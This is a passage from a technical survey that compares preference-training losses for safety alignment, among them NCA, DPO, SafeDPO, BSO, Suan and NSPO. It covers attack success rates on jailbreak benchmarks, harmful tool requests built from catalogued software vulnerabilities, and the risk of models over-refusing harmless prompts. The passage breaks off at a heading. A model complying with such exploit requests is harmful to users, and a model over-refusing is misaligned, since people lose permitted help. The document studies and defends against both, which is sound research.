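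If the test had about 1,400 problems, the starting model solved about 17 and Safe-NCA about 21. Safe-SPPO solved about 10, Safe-IPO 7, Safe-DPO 6 and Safe-rDPO 3, and the model trained with another loss, EXO, solved none. NCA's apparent improvement of about four problems could easily be chance.

The drops in score under the other methods are harder to explain by chance. A fall from 17 correct answers to 3 is probably too large to be due to which problems the test contains, and the score fell under every other loss that made the model much safer. NCA may have preserved something that these losses damaged, as it did in Chen and colleagues' reasoning experiments. But Falcon failed almost 99% of the problems before safety training, so the test can't show what would happen to a model that is good at mathematics. A score this low might also depend on whether the model wrote its answers in the expected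 format.

### A better trade-off or weaker training?

The ten losses that use a reference model fall into two groups. Three, SPPO, NCA and KTO, score each response separately, although KTO also measures it against a shared baseline. The other seven, including DPO, robust DPO and IPO, depend on the gap between responses. All seven gap-based losses produced higher safety scores and lower attack success rates than the other three. A random ranking would put the three separate-response losses last one time in 120. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a similar division on general instructions.

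The limits built into the losses may explain part of this ranking. NCA limits only how far it pushes the chosen response up, while SPPO also limits how far it pushes the rejected response down. At a beta of 0.1, SPPO stops pushing the harmful response down once that response is about 150 times less likely than before. SPPO, which has the tighter limits, was less safe than NCA. Alami and colleagues did not test this explanation.

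NCA's balance between safety and general ability might not be special if NCA only changed the model less than DPO did. A DPO run with a larger beta, or one that stopped earlier, might also have given 98% safety with little damage elsewhere. Testing this would require training several models with each loss at different betas, plotting safety against general ability, and checking whether NCA's curve lies above the others. Alami and colleagues publish only one point for each loss, and they do not report beta, the learning rate or how far each model moved from the reference model. Robust DPO shows that a large gain in safety doesn't have to lower the general average, but its result is also a single point.

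Anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess the beta. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends 0.01 for NCA in its example code, saying that this makes the absolute-likelihood part of the loss dominate. The gradients calculated earlier suggest the opposite, since NCA at first behaves much like DPO when beta is that small.

### What the safety score counts

A model that refused everything would score perfectly on both safety measures. Alami and colleagues did not test for over-refusal, although their survey of earlier work describes a benchmark for it. The models with the best safety scores could therefore be better at recognising harmful requests or just more likely to refuse in general, and NCA's lower score could partly be due to answering more borderline requests.

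The general benchmarks give only indirect evidence about over-refusal. Four of the six are multiple-choice tests scored by which option the model assigns the highest probability, so a habit of refusing would hardly affect them. IFEval requires the model to write a response, and Safe-IPO lost 11.3 points on it. That might be a sign of over-refusal, though other damage could have the same effect. Safe-NCA lost 1.6 points and Safe-rDPO lost none.

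Another reason for caution about the safest models is that Safe-rDPO gave unsafe responses to 0.14% of the plain prompts but only 0.06% of the adversarial ones, which were altered to defeat its training. It may have learned to decline anything that looks unusual, including harmless requests. The altered prompts may also have been harder to understand. Safe-NCA showed the more familiar pattern, giving more unsafe responses to the adversarial prompts.

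A response can also be rated safe without being a refusal. Llama Guard checks whether a response contains harmful content, so an evasive remark or nonsense can pass. This matters because the theoretical case for NCA is that it keeps the chosen refusal likely. If DPO instead made Falcon more likely to answer dangerous prompts with nonsense, Falcon's safety score would still rise. Alami and colleagues do not report the likelihood of the chosen responses or a separate refusal rate, so their experiment doesn't show whether NCA gave Falcon better refusals than DPO did.

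The judge can make mistakes too, and the paper reports no human check of its verdicts. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* (2025), which studies DPO, compares the same judge with human preferences on a large scale, but on other models' responses. Even a small error rate in the judge could change the ranking of the losses that score above 99%. The gap between NCA and robust DPO under attack is probably too large to be explained by random errors. *Efficient Safety Retrofitting Against Jailbreaking for LLMs* also found that a model's size and family strongly influence how much safety training changes it, so other models may not match Falcon's numbers.

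### A doubt about the formula

The formula for Safe-NCA in the paper appears to contain a slip. Its first term subtracts from the chosen response's log ratio a second log ratio, for the rejected response, that divides the trained model's probability by itself. The logarithm of one is zero, so this second ratio has no effect and the formula is the ordinary pairwise NCA loss. But a ratio that is always one has no purpose, and a reader might suppose that the reference model belonged in the denominator. The loss would then be

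$$-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_l)$$

This is the DPO loss with two extra terms that lower the probability of both responses. When both responses lose 10 nats in the earlier phishing example, NCA's loss rises by 0.2, while this loss falls from 1.150 to 0.780. It would reward the model for making both the refusal and the harmful email less likely, and it could approach zero if both became impossible.

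Alami and colleagues probably used the ordinary loss. They cite Chen and colleagues as its source, and the first term in Chen and colleagues' version contains only the chosen response's implicit reward. Their label for the formula, "NCA Pair", also resembles `nca_pair`, TRL's name for the ordinary loss. They don't say which software they used, so only the training code could confirm which loss it was.

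### Refusing harmful tool requests

The second experiment tested refusal in models that act on a computer. Halloran (2025), in *MCP Safety Training*, studied models that use the model context protocol (MCP), an open standard that lets a language model call outside tools, for example to read or edit files. An attacker who gets one harmful request past such a model may gain access to the user's system. The test requests were friendly and lacked the alarming words that usually trigger a refusal, so the model had to recognise the harm from what each request would do.

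Halloran used GPT-4o to turn entries from a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities into 1,150 harmful requests that the available tools could carry out. The training set used 1,035 of these and 1,035 harmless requests, and the test set used the other 115 and 171 harmless requests. For a harmful request, the chosen response was a fixed refusal message and the rejected response was the tool calls that would carry out the attack. For a harmless request, the chosen response used the right tool and the rejected response used its opposite, such as writing to a file instead of reading it. There were 4,410 training pairs in all.

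These pairs include harmless requests, but none has a refusal as the rejected response, so nothing in the data directly penalises refusing a harmless request. The same gap caused trouble in OpenAI's reward model. Training does make the correct tool calls more likely, which indirectly discourages refusal.

Halloran trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, with ten losses from TRL, including DPO, NCA and APO-zero. Each run made 15 passes through the data at a learning rate of 5e-7. Other settings stayed at their defaults, and TRL's default beta is 0.1. NCA therefore ran with the same beta and learning rate that Chen and colleagues used for pairs of reasoning answers. Halloran didn't tune the settings separately for each loss.

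Each model responded to every test request ten times. The main measure was the strict refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model refused all ten times. If a model refuses a request 90% of the time and the ten attempts are independent, it refuses all ten only about 35% of the time. Halloran argues that average refusal rates make models look safer than they are, because an attacker can try again and needs to succeed only once.

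DPO had the highest strict refusal rate, 23.9%, and did 2.1 times as well as the other losses on average. A typical alternative would therefore have refused about 11% of the requests consistently. The paper shows NCA's result only in a bar chart, and its text says only that NCA ranked below DPO. The test used little more than a hundred requests, so the standard error on DPO's rate is about four points. DPO's lead over the typical alternative is probably real, but differences of a few points among the other nine losses could easily be due to chance.

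*Training-Free Refusal of MCP Exploits via Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Halloran, 2026) reports the same comparison by average refusal rate. DPO is again highest, at 31.4%, up from 15% before training, and the text again gives no figure for NCA. Both papers use the same model, losses and number of pairs, so this looks like a second measure of the same experiment rather than an independent confirmation.

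The limit on NCA's upward push may have hurt its results here. If a model can refuse only by giving the fixed message, it must give that message with a probability of at least 93% on each attempt to have an even chance of refusing all ten times. At a beta of 0.1, NCA can raise the message's log-probability by at most 6.9 nats, so the message would need a starting probability of at least about one in 1,100. If it started lower, the push would reverse before the model became reliable. This calculation is rough, because the model can refuse in other words and training on one prompt affects the others. The limit also can't be the only factor, because DPO beat APO-zero, which has no such limit.

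DPO beat NCA on safety in both experiments, but the absolute results were far apart. Safe-NCA responded safely to 98% of ALERT's plain prompts. In the tool experiment, even with the best loss, the small model complied at least once with about three-quarters of the harmful requests. The tool requests were harder to recognise as harmful, and the model was a tenth of the size and trained on a tenth as many pairs. The tool test also required ten refusals out of ten, whereas ALERT counted any harmless response as a success.

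The starting model also made a large difference, at least with DPO. In Halloran's 2026 results, DPO raised the average refusal rate of Llama-3.2-1B from 15% to 31%, but that of Llama-3.1-8B only from 35% to 43%. Two DeepSeek reasoning models hardly changed, going from 14% to 15% and from 16% to 18%. The ranking of the ten losses comes from the model on which DPO worked best in relative terms, and NCA might rank differently on another model.

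Training didn't capture all the benefit of the data. Halloran also gave the models relevant examples from the training set with each request, labelled as behaviour to follow or avoid. This raised the small Llama model's average refusal rate to 28% without training and to 58% after DPO. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 95% without training. Neither paper reports combining this method with NCA.

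Halloran reports that the models accepted nearly all harmless requests in all ten attempts, both before and after DPO, but gives no such figure for the NCA-trained model. The result also partly reflects how Halloran chose the refusal judge, which was to try several classifiers and require the final one to count every response to the harmless test requests as an acceptance. A judge chosen this way would tend to miss a few refusals phrased in unusual words.

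## How does it compare with objectives designed for safety?

NCA makes responses with good labels more likely and responses with bad labels less likely, and it treats safety labels like any others. Newer objectives add separate safety labels, stricter limits on how far the model drifts, or protection for its general abilities. The papers that introduced five of them (KLDO, SafeDPO, BSO, Suan and NSPO) did not test NCA, so there is no direct evidence that these objectives make NCA unnecessary. A developer could also combine some of their additions with NCA, though nobody is known to have tried.

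### Estimating the ratio between wanted and unwanted responses

The loaded-die example showed that a classifier can recover the ratio between two probability distributions. Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, use the same idea to explain safety training in general. They treat wanted and unwanted responses as samples from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$. The ratio

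$$R(x,y)=\frac{p_+(y\mid x)}{p_-(y\mid x)}$$

is high for responses that are mostly wanted and low for those that are mostly unwanted. A good loss should lead the model to multiply each reference probability by some increasing function of this ratio.

Haldar and colleagues show that training with several known losses also estimates a divergence, a number that is zero when two distributions match and grows as they move apart. KTO estimates the total variation distance. BCO, a loss that classifies single responses as wanted or unwanted, estimates the Jensen–Shannon divergence. DPO estimates a quantity that isn't a standard divergence. In a simulation with two bell curves, this quantity levelled off sooner than the others as the curves moved apart, so Haldar and colleagues expected DPO to do worse on safety data, where refusals and harmful answers differ greatly.

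None of these losses estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so they proposed one that does, KLDO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KLDO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{+}[r_\theta]+\log\mathbb{E}_{-}[e^{r_\theta}]$$

The averages run over wanted and unwanted responses, and $r_\theta$ is the implicit reward. Adding the same number to every implicit reward leaves this loss unchanged. So KLDO, like DPO, doesn't by itself stop the likelihood of the wanted responses from falling.

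The paper does not discuss NCA, but the formulas show where it belongs. The BCO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{+}[\log\sigma(r_\theta-\delta)]-\mathbb{E}_{-}[\log\sigma(\delta-r_\theta)]$$

where $\delta$ is a reference constant. If $\delta$ is zero and the second average covers chosen and rejected responses in equal numbers, this is pairwise NCA. NCA therefore estimates how common a response is among the chosen responses relative to the whole dataset, while BCO compares it with the rejected ones alone.

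For example, suppose a refusal makes up 30% of the chosen responses to a prompt and 3% of the rejected ones. BCO's ratio is 10, which gives a target of 2.30 above $\delta$. The refusal makes up 16.5% of the combined data, so NCA's ratio is 1.82 and its target is 0.60. If the refusal never appears among the rejected responses, BCO's target has no upper limit. Half of the combined data are chosen responses, so NCA's ratio can't exceed 2 and its target can't exceed $\ln 2$.

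Haldar and colleagues trained five models with four losses and tested them on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate.

| Model | DPO | KTO | BCO | KLDO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.15% | 13.27% | 4.66% | 10.77% |
| Llama 2 7B | 21.15% | 3.27% | 0.00% | 8.08% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.00% | 4.23% | 1.73% | 2.88% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.69% | 40.38% | 3.08% | 1.92% |
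| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.62% | 0.96% | 0.58% | 0.19% |

BCO, the loss here most similar to NCA, beat DPO on all five models. KLDO beat DPO on four, and a GPT-4o judge preferred KLDO's ordinary answers to BCO's on three. This ranking is almost the reverse of the one on Falcon, where Alami and colleagues found that every gap-based loss was safer than every loss that scores responses separately.

The two studies differ in their models, data and training settings, so we can't tell which difference matters. Most of the models here had no earlier training in following instructions. The DPO result on Mistral also looks like a specific failure, since the model answered ordinary questions well but hardly learned to refuse. BCO's success is encouraging for NCA, but NCA's lower ceiling could make it behave differently.

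### Compliance-refusal data against preference data

Haldar and colleagues also tested whether the choice of rejected responses matters. They made two datasets with the same prompts. In both, harmful prompts had a fixed refusal as the chosen response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. Safe prompts had a good answer as the chosen response in both datasets, but the rejected response was a less good answer in the preference dataset and the fixed refusal in the compliance-refusal dataset.

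They trained Llama 3.2 1B on each dataset and measured attack success. They also measured how far apart the model's internal representations of safe and harmful prompts were, using the Bhattacharyya distance, which is larger when two clusters overlap less.

| Loss | Attack success, preference data | Attack success, compliance-refusal data | Distance, preference data | Distance, compliance-refusal data |
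|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 8.84% | 6.15% | 2.53 | 2.91 |
| KTO | 32.12% | 13.27% | 2.91 | 3.71 |
| BCO | 9.80% | 4.66% | 2.79 | 6.50 |
| KLDO | 22.12% | 10.77% | 2.53 | 5.75 |

With all four losses, penalising refusals of safe prompts made the model better at refusing harmful ones. As with the medication pairs, the model can't fit this data by refusing everything, so it has to distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

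The same reasoning should apply to NCA, since it also lowers the likelihood of rejected refusals. But the evidence comes from one small model on one benchmark, and Haldar and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. Their safe prompts were ordinary instructions, which are easy to distinguish from requests for harm, so they don't replace harmless prompts that look harmful, such as the question about killing a frozen program.

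### Separate labels for helpfulness and safety

A single preference label can hide a conflict between helpfulness and safety, because the most helpful answer to a dangerous request is often the harmful one. In *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO on PKU-SafeRLHF, which labels helpfulness and safety separately. With the same loss, training on the helpfulness labels raised attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 7.5% to 57.3%, while training on the safety labels lowered it to 5.7%.

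SafeDPO uses both kinds of label. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, start from a strict goal: the model should give the most helpful response it can, but never an unsafe one. They show that a developer can pursue this goal by changing the pairs before training:

- If the more helpful response is safe, keep the pair as it is.
- If the more helpful response is unsafe and the other is safe, swap them, so that the safe one becomes the chosen response.
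- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

The loss is then DPO with an optional margin $\Delta$. When the chosen response is safe and the rejected one is unsafe, the gap between their implicit rewards must be larger by $\Delta$ to give the same loss. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the ideal solution. The margin only makes training push harder towards that solution. They assume that the original model gives safe responses some minimum probability on every prompt.

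In their conference poster, Kim and colleagues report nearly 100% safety, but "at the cost of conservativeness". They tested for conservativeness on XSTest, a benchmark of harmless prompts that look dangerous. Their baselines included several versions of DPO and one reinforcement learning method, but not NCA.

### BSO and the ratio it matches

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BSO* (Bregman safety optimization), derive a family of losses that includes SafeDPO. Each pair has a more helpful response $y_w$, a less helpful one $y_l$, and safety labels $s_w$ and $s_l$, which are 1 for unsafe and 0 for safe. The reward of a response is its helpfulness, minus a penalty $C$ if it is unsafe.

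Let $u=r_\theta(x,y_w)-r_\theta(x,y_l)$ be the gap that DPO also uses. BSO trains the model so that two ratios match:

$$R_{\text{data}}=\frac{P(y_l\text{ more helpful})}{P(y_w\text{ more helpful})},\qquad R_\theta=e^{-u-C(s_w-s_l)}$$

Suppose $C$ is 5 and 80% of people find $y_w$ more helpful, so the data ratio is 0.25. If both responses are safe, the ratios match at a gap of 1.39. The gap must be 6.39 if only $y_l$ is unsafe, and −3.61 if only $y_w$ is unsafe. In the last case, the model should favour the less helpful but safe response.

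To measure how badly the ratios match, BSO uses a Bregman divergence. Take a convex function $h$, draw its tangent at one number, and measure how far the curve lies above the tangent at another. The result is zero only when the two numbers are equal. Nobody can observe $R_{\text{data}}$ for a single pair, but Nguyen and colleagues show that minimising this divergence is equivalent to minimising a loss that doesn't contain it:

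$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BSO}}=\mathbb{E}\big[h'(R_\theta)\,R_\theta-h(R_\theta)-h'(1/R_\theta)\big]$$

Each choice of $h$ gives a different loss with the same theoretical optimum. A logistic choice reduces the formula to $\log(1+R_\theta)$, which equals $-\log\sigma(u+C(s_w-s_l))$. This is the SafeDPO loss with $C$ as its margin. If both responses have the same safety label, it reduces to the DPO loss.

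Pairwise NCA also uses a logistic loss, but it falls outside the BSO family because it estimates a separate ratio for each response, while every BSO loss depends only on the gap between the two responses. BSO therefore adds safety labels but doesn't fix DPO's problem of the chosen response becoming less likely during training. BSO's guarantee of reaching the ideal model assumes that the data cover every possible response, which no real dataset does.

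The choice of $h$ determines how strongly each pair affects training. Under the logistic loss, a pair's weight is $R_\theta/(1+R_\theta)$, which never exceeds 1. Nguyen and colleagues prefer a function whose weight keeps growing:

$$W(R_\theta)=\tfrac14\big(R_\theta^{\,1+\lambda}+R_\theta^{-\lambda}\big)$$

This gives 0.5 when $R_\theta$ is 1, as in DPO, and a larger value for pairs in which the model doesn't yet favour the safe response enough. They set $\lambda$ to 0.2 and $C$ to 30. They apply the same swapping and discarding as SafeDPO, because training with a very large $C$ is unstable.

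These settings are more extreme than the paper suggests. At the start of training, a pair with a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one has $R_\theta=e^{30}$. The formula gives it a weight of about $10^{15}$, compared with 0.5 for a pair of safe responses. The training settings cap the size of each gradient, which would prevent the model from breaking down. But in any batch with both kinds of pair, the safe responses' helpfulness ranking would have almost no influence. Unless the code differs from the formula, this conflicts with the paper's explanation that BSO works by balancing safety and helpfulness.

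Nguyen and colleagues compared BSO with SafeDPO, supervised fine-tuning, SafeRLHF (reinforcement learning with separate reward and cost models) and SACPO (which trains for helpfulness first and safety second) on Qwen 2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 3B. In their plots, BSO has the best combination of helpfulness and safety on both models. Its advantage was smaller on Llama, the larger model, and on Qwen it was only slightly safer than SafeDPO. BSO also ranked first on both measures in a second evaluation of the Llama model, with DeepSeek-V4 as the judge.

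BSO's results depended on its settings. On Qwen, both measures dropped sharply when $\lambda$ reached 0.6, and a $C$ of 40 or more made the model overly cautious without making it safer. Nguyen and colleagues warn that strong safety training may cause over-refusal, but they did not test for it on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### Adding safety labels to NCA

SafeDPO's changes to the pairs don't depend on DPO, so a developer could swap and discard pairs in the same way and then train with NCA. In the Falcon experiment, the chosen response was already the less harmful one, so swapping would have changed little.

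Scored NCA can also include the penalty $C$ directly by subtracting it from the scores of unsafe responses. Suppose a judge rates the helpfulness of four answers to a dangerous request, alpha is 2, and $C$ is 10.

| Response | Helpfulness | Target without the penalty | Score with the penalty | Target with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed harmful instructions | 9 | 0.99 | −1 | −2.83 |
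| Refusal with safe, relevant advice | 7 | −0.01 | 7 | 1.17 |
| Bare refusal | 4 | −1.51 | 4 | −0.33 |
| Vague harmful instructions | 2 | −2.51 | −8 | −6.33 |

Without the penalty, NCA would make the detailed harmful instructions more likely. Adding the penalty would make both harmful answers less likely and lead NCA to favour the refusal with advice. The helpfulness scores would still separate the two refusals. NCA uses only the differences between scores, so the penalty has no effect when all four answers are unsafe. The developer would have to discard such a set, as SafeDPO does with unsafe pairs.

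### Keeping both responses near the reference model

In *Suan*, Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026) address over-refusal and falling likelihood. They fine-tuned eight base models of 7 to 12 billion parameters to follow instructions, then trained them on PKU-SafeRLHF with different losses. The models trained with DPO and SafeDPO were among the safest, but they also refused more harmless requests and gave worse answers. Cherednichenko and Klypa tracked likelihood in one run, on Gemma 2, and the chosen responses became much less likely under both losses. IPO avoided most of the over-refusal but improved safety only slightly.

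Their own loss, Suan, adds a term that grows as either response moves away from its reference probability:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Suan}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}+\tau\right)+\beta\sum_{y\in\{y_w,y_l\}}\log\cosh\!\left(\tfrac12\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)$$

NCA already contains a term of this kind, although Cherednichenko and Klypa do not mention it. Since $-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r)=\log(2\cosh(r/2))$, the pairwise NCA loss is the same as

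$$-\tfrac12\log\sigma(r_w)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r_l)+\log\!\big(2\cosh(r_w/2)\big)$$

The last term keeps the chosen response's probability close to the reference model's. NCA has no such term for the rejected response, so it never stops lowering a harmful answer's probability, while Suan also pulls that probability back towards its original value.

Models trained with Suan were nearly as safe as those trained with DPO, and they over-refused less and gave better answers. The comparison somewhat favours Suan, because Cherednichenko and Klypa tuned its settings on three of the test benchmarks but ran the other losses at their published defaults. In a separate test on Llama 3.1, they also varied beta for DPO and SafeDPO, and Suan still did better on helpfulness and over-refusal.

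The formula also suggests that Suan is weak on pairs with a short refusal and a long harmful answer. Its first term compares the two responses' raw probabilities, and shorter responses are usually more probable. In the phishing example, the refusal starts at a log-probability of −14 and the email at −30. With $\tau$ at 1, as in the paper, Suan's push on each response is about 0.00000004, so training would hardly change this pair. NCA compares each response with its own starting probability, so the difference in length doesn't matter at the start, and NCA's push is 0.25.

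Balanced DPO also treats the two responses differently. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* that a model can learn more from one response in a pair than from the other, and that this imbalance makes safety training overfit. They use mutual information, a measure of statistical dependence, to adjust how strongly training acts on each response.

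### Restricting the update instead of the loss

Safety training can damage general ability because the same weights handle dangerous and ordinary requests. Niu and colleagues propose null-space constrained policy optimization (NSPO), which restricts how training can change those weights.

Much of a language model consists of matrices that multiply an input vector to produce an output vector. Let $W$ be one of these matrices, and let the columns of $K$ be the inputs it receives when the model processes ordinary text. If training adds a change $\Delta$ to the matrix, its outputs on that text become

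$$(W+\Delta)K=WK+\Delta K$$

If $\Delta K$ is zero, the outputs stay the same. NSPO removes the part of every update that would make $\Delta K$ nonzero.

For example, suppose every ordinary input points along $(1,0)$ and a dangerous request produces the input $(0.6,0.8)$. A safety update of $(3,4)$ to one row of the matrix would change the output by 3 on the input $(1,0)$ and by 5 on the dangerous one. NSPO removes the first component, leaving $(0,4)$. This update doesn't change the output on ordinary inputs, but still changes it by 3.2 on the dangerous one.

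Niu and colleagues compute the allowed directions once, from 1,000 samples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code. Real inputs use almost every direction slightly, so NSPO allows changes in directions that the samples barely use. The protection is therefore approximate, and it covers other tasks only if they produce similar inputs.

NSPO trains the model with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several responses to a prompt, the safety classifier Llama Guard 4 scores them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. NSPO needed about 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, or 40% of the dataset, and no preference pairs. The table compares it with DPO trained on the full dataset's safety labels. The first three rows show attack success rates, where lower is better, and the rest show scores for general ability.

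| Test | Llama 3 8B before | DPO | NSPO | Qwen 2.5 7B before | DPO | NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.50 | 5.67 | 0.18 | 13.83 | 18.33 | 0.50 |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15 | 14.83 | 16.81 | 41.88 | 40.91 | 19.54 |
| ALERT | 3.81 | 3.26 | 1.00 | 8.62 | 9.61 | 0.81 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 63.79 | 57.78 | 63.64 | 71.71 | 71.35 | 71.74 |
| AlpacaEval | 96.15 | 93.60 | 93.23 | 94.35 | 94.47 | 94.33 |
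| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 75.44 | 62.55 | 76.42 | 81.65 | 80.67 | 81.96 |
| MATH | 27.55 | 22.85 | 27.10 | 74.80 | 74.27 | 75.05 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 13.37 | 10.71 | 13.43 | 24.07 | 26.09 | 24.05 |

DPO lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 13 points, while NSPO left it slightly above its starting score. On Qwen, DPO did little harm to general ability but didn't make the model clearly safer. With an equal mix of safety and helpfulness labels, DPO still reduced Llama's GSM8K score to 63.76 and doubled the success rate of HarmBench attacks on it to 15.58%.

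NSPO also differs from DPO in generating new responses and having a classifier score them, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of restricting the update. A second experiment, which compares NSPO with GRPO, isolates it better. Unrestricted GRPO made the models safe but damaged their general abilities, and adding the usual penalty for departing from the reference model preserved those abilities but lost much of the safety. NSPO kept most of both. BFPO, which trains on a mix of safety and general data, did too. It raised Llama's GSM8K score to 78.32 and reduced the success rate of HarmBench attacks to 4.16%.

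Niu and colleagues did not test for over-refusal. Their general samples protect mathematics and code but don't specifically include harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. A developer could add such questions, but if the model represents them much like dangerous requests, protecting them would also block some of the changes needed for refusal.

A developer could restrict NCA's updates in the same way, because the method works on gradients from any loss. This might protect general ability better than NCA's limit on the chosen response, which controls only the likelihood of responses in the training data.

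### What each method needs

| Method | Training data | Separate safety labels | Other models during training | New responses during training | What it controls directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise NCA | Chosen and rejected pairs | No | Reference model | No | Each response's likelihood relative to the reference |
| KLDO | Responses marked wanted or unwanted | No | Reference model | No | The difference in implicit reward between the two groups |
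| SafeDPO | Pairs ranked by helpfulness | Yes | Reference model | No | The gap within a pair, with a margin for safety |
| BSO | Pairs ranked by helpfulness | Yes | Reference model | No | The same gap, and how strongly each pair counts |
| Suan | Chosen and rejected pairs | No | Reference model | No | The gap, and how far both responses move from the reference |
| NSPO | Safety prompts and a sample of general tasks | No | Safety classifier | Yes | The effect of each update on general tasks |

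## Has it been used on models that see or generate images?

A method closely related to NCA improves image generators, but arXiv searches in October 2026 for NCA's name and for TRL's `nca_pair` option found no study of NCA on a vision-language model, for safety or any other purpose. The nearest safety evidence comes from studies of models trained with supervised fine-tuning, DPO or reinforcement learning. In those studies, the training data often mattered more than the loss, because a model can learn to refuse based on a request's wording without using the image.

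### Methods with similar names

NCA would change a vision-language model's text answers. Condition contrastive alignment (CCA) is a related loss for models that generate images. Contrastive image-text training, the technique behind OpenAI's CLIP, is a different method.

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for a caption. Its loss, as *SLIP* (2025) describes it, is InfoNCE, one letter away from InfoNCA. Training takes a batch of $N$ images with their captions and makes each image more similar to its own caption than to the others. If $s_{ij}$ is the scaled similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$, half of the loss is

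$$-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

and the other half matches captions to images in the same way. InfoNCA has a fraction of the same shape, with implicit rewards in place of similarities. But CLIP's training has no reference model and no chosen or rejected responses. CLIP doesn't write text either, so it can't refuse anything. Many vision-language models contain an image encoder trained like this, which doesn't mean that NCA played any part in their training.

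### A related loss for image generators

Chen, Su and colleagues (2024) introduced CCA in *Toward Guidance-Free AR Visual Generation via Condition Contrastive Alignment*. They call NCA, from an earlier paper also led by Chen, perhaps the most similar method for language models.

CCA works on models that write an image as a sequence of tokens. These models usually need classifier-free guidance to make good images: at every step the model makes one prediction with the requested label and one without it, then exaggerates the difference. This doubles the cost of generating an image. CCA trains the model to get a similar result from a single prediction. For an image $x$ with its correct label $c$ and a label $c'$ taken from another image, the loss is

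$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CCA}}=-\log\sigma(r_\theta(c,x))-\lambda\log\sigma(-r_\theta(c',x))$$

where $r_\theta$ is the implicit reward of the image given the label. NCA compares two responses to one prompt, while CCA compares two prompts for one output. CCA also lacks the term that makes NCA stop pushing up a chosen response at $\ln 2$, and it has an adjustable weight, $\lambda$, which was 10,000 in some runs.

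The next table shows results for two image generators without guidance. FID measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. Recall measures how much of the variety in real images the model covers.

| Training | LlamaGen-L, FID | LlamaGen-L, recall | VAR-d24, FID | VAR-d24, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 19.00 | 0.67 | 6.20 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 61.69 | 0.40 | 7.53 | 0.34 |
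| Unlearning | 12.22 | 0.64 | 5.55 | 0.61 |
| CCA | 3.43 | 0.52 | 2.63 | 0.55 |

DPO failed even at the best of four beta values. The likelihood of correctly labelled images kept falling during training, and Chen, Su and colleagues suggest that this may explain the collapse. The unlearning loss raises the likelihood of correct pairs and lowers that of mismatched ones without a reference model. It helped only a little, which is consistent with the text results, where removing the reference model harmed NCA. CCA gave much better images after one pass through the data, though they were somewhat less varied.

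This is good evidence that scoring examples separately against a reference model can work on images. It doesn't show whether the approach works for safety training, since the data were ordinary ImageNet pictures with no harmful requests. The method also doesn't transfer easily to diffusion models, another common kind of image generator, because CCA and NCA both need to calculate likelihoods directly and diffusion models don't allow that. *SCALE* (2026), a later method with "contrastive alignment" in its full name, also aims to remove guidance, but it compares a model's predictions on real images with its predictions on images it generated.

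### What changes when the request includes an image

On a vision-language model the NCA loss keeps its form. Only the implicit reward changes, because both probabilities now depend on an image $m$ as well as a text $q$:

$$r_\theta(m,q,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid m,q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid m,q)}$$

This formula doesn't require the model to use the image. *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?* (2026), a paper on models that read microscope slides of tissue, explains the problem for DPO. Both answers in a pair refer to the same slide, so the model can lower the loss just by learning which answer usually goes with the question. The paper's remedy is to add a second slide with the opposite finding. *Modality-Fair Preference Optimization for Trustworthy MLLM Alignment* (2024) similarly reports that training on text preferences alone improved a model but overfitted it to text.

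NCA has the same weakness, and the same remedy should work. Suppose the question "How do I make this?" appears once with a picture of a bomb and once with a picture of a cake. A refusal is the chosen response for the bomb and the rejected one for the cake. If a model ignores the images, the refusal has the same implicit reward $r$ in both cases, and its part of the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(r)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-r)=-\log\sigma(r)-\log\sigma(-r)$$

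If the model makes the refusal equally more or less likely for every picture, the loss is lowest at $r=0$, where training started. To reduce the loss further, the model has to tell the pictures apart. But if the data always pair pictures of bombs with "How do I make this?" and pictures of cakes with "What is this called?", the model can rely on the wording of the question instead.

A drop in the likelihood of chosen responses is also a concern for vision-language models, and *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (2025) cites several studies that found it. NCA resists this drop, which would still be useful for these models, but it wouldn't make them base their answers on the image.

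### Refusals that depend on one word

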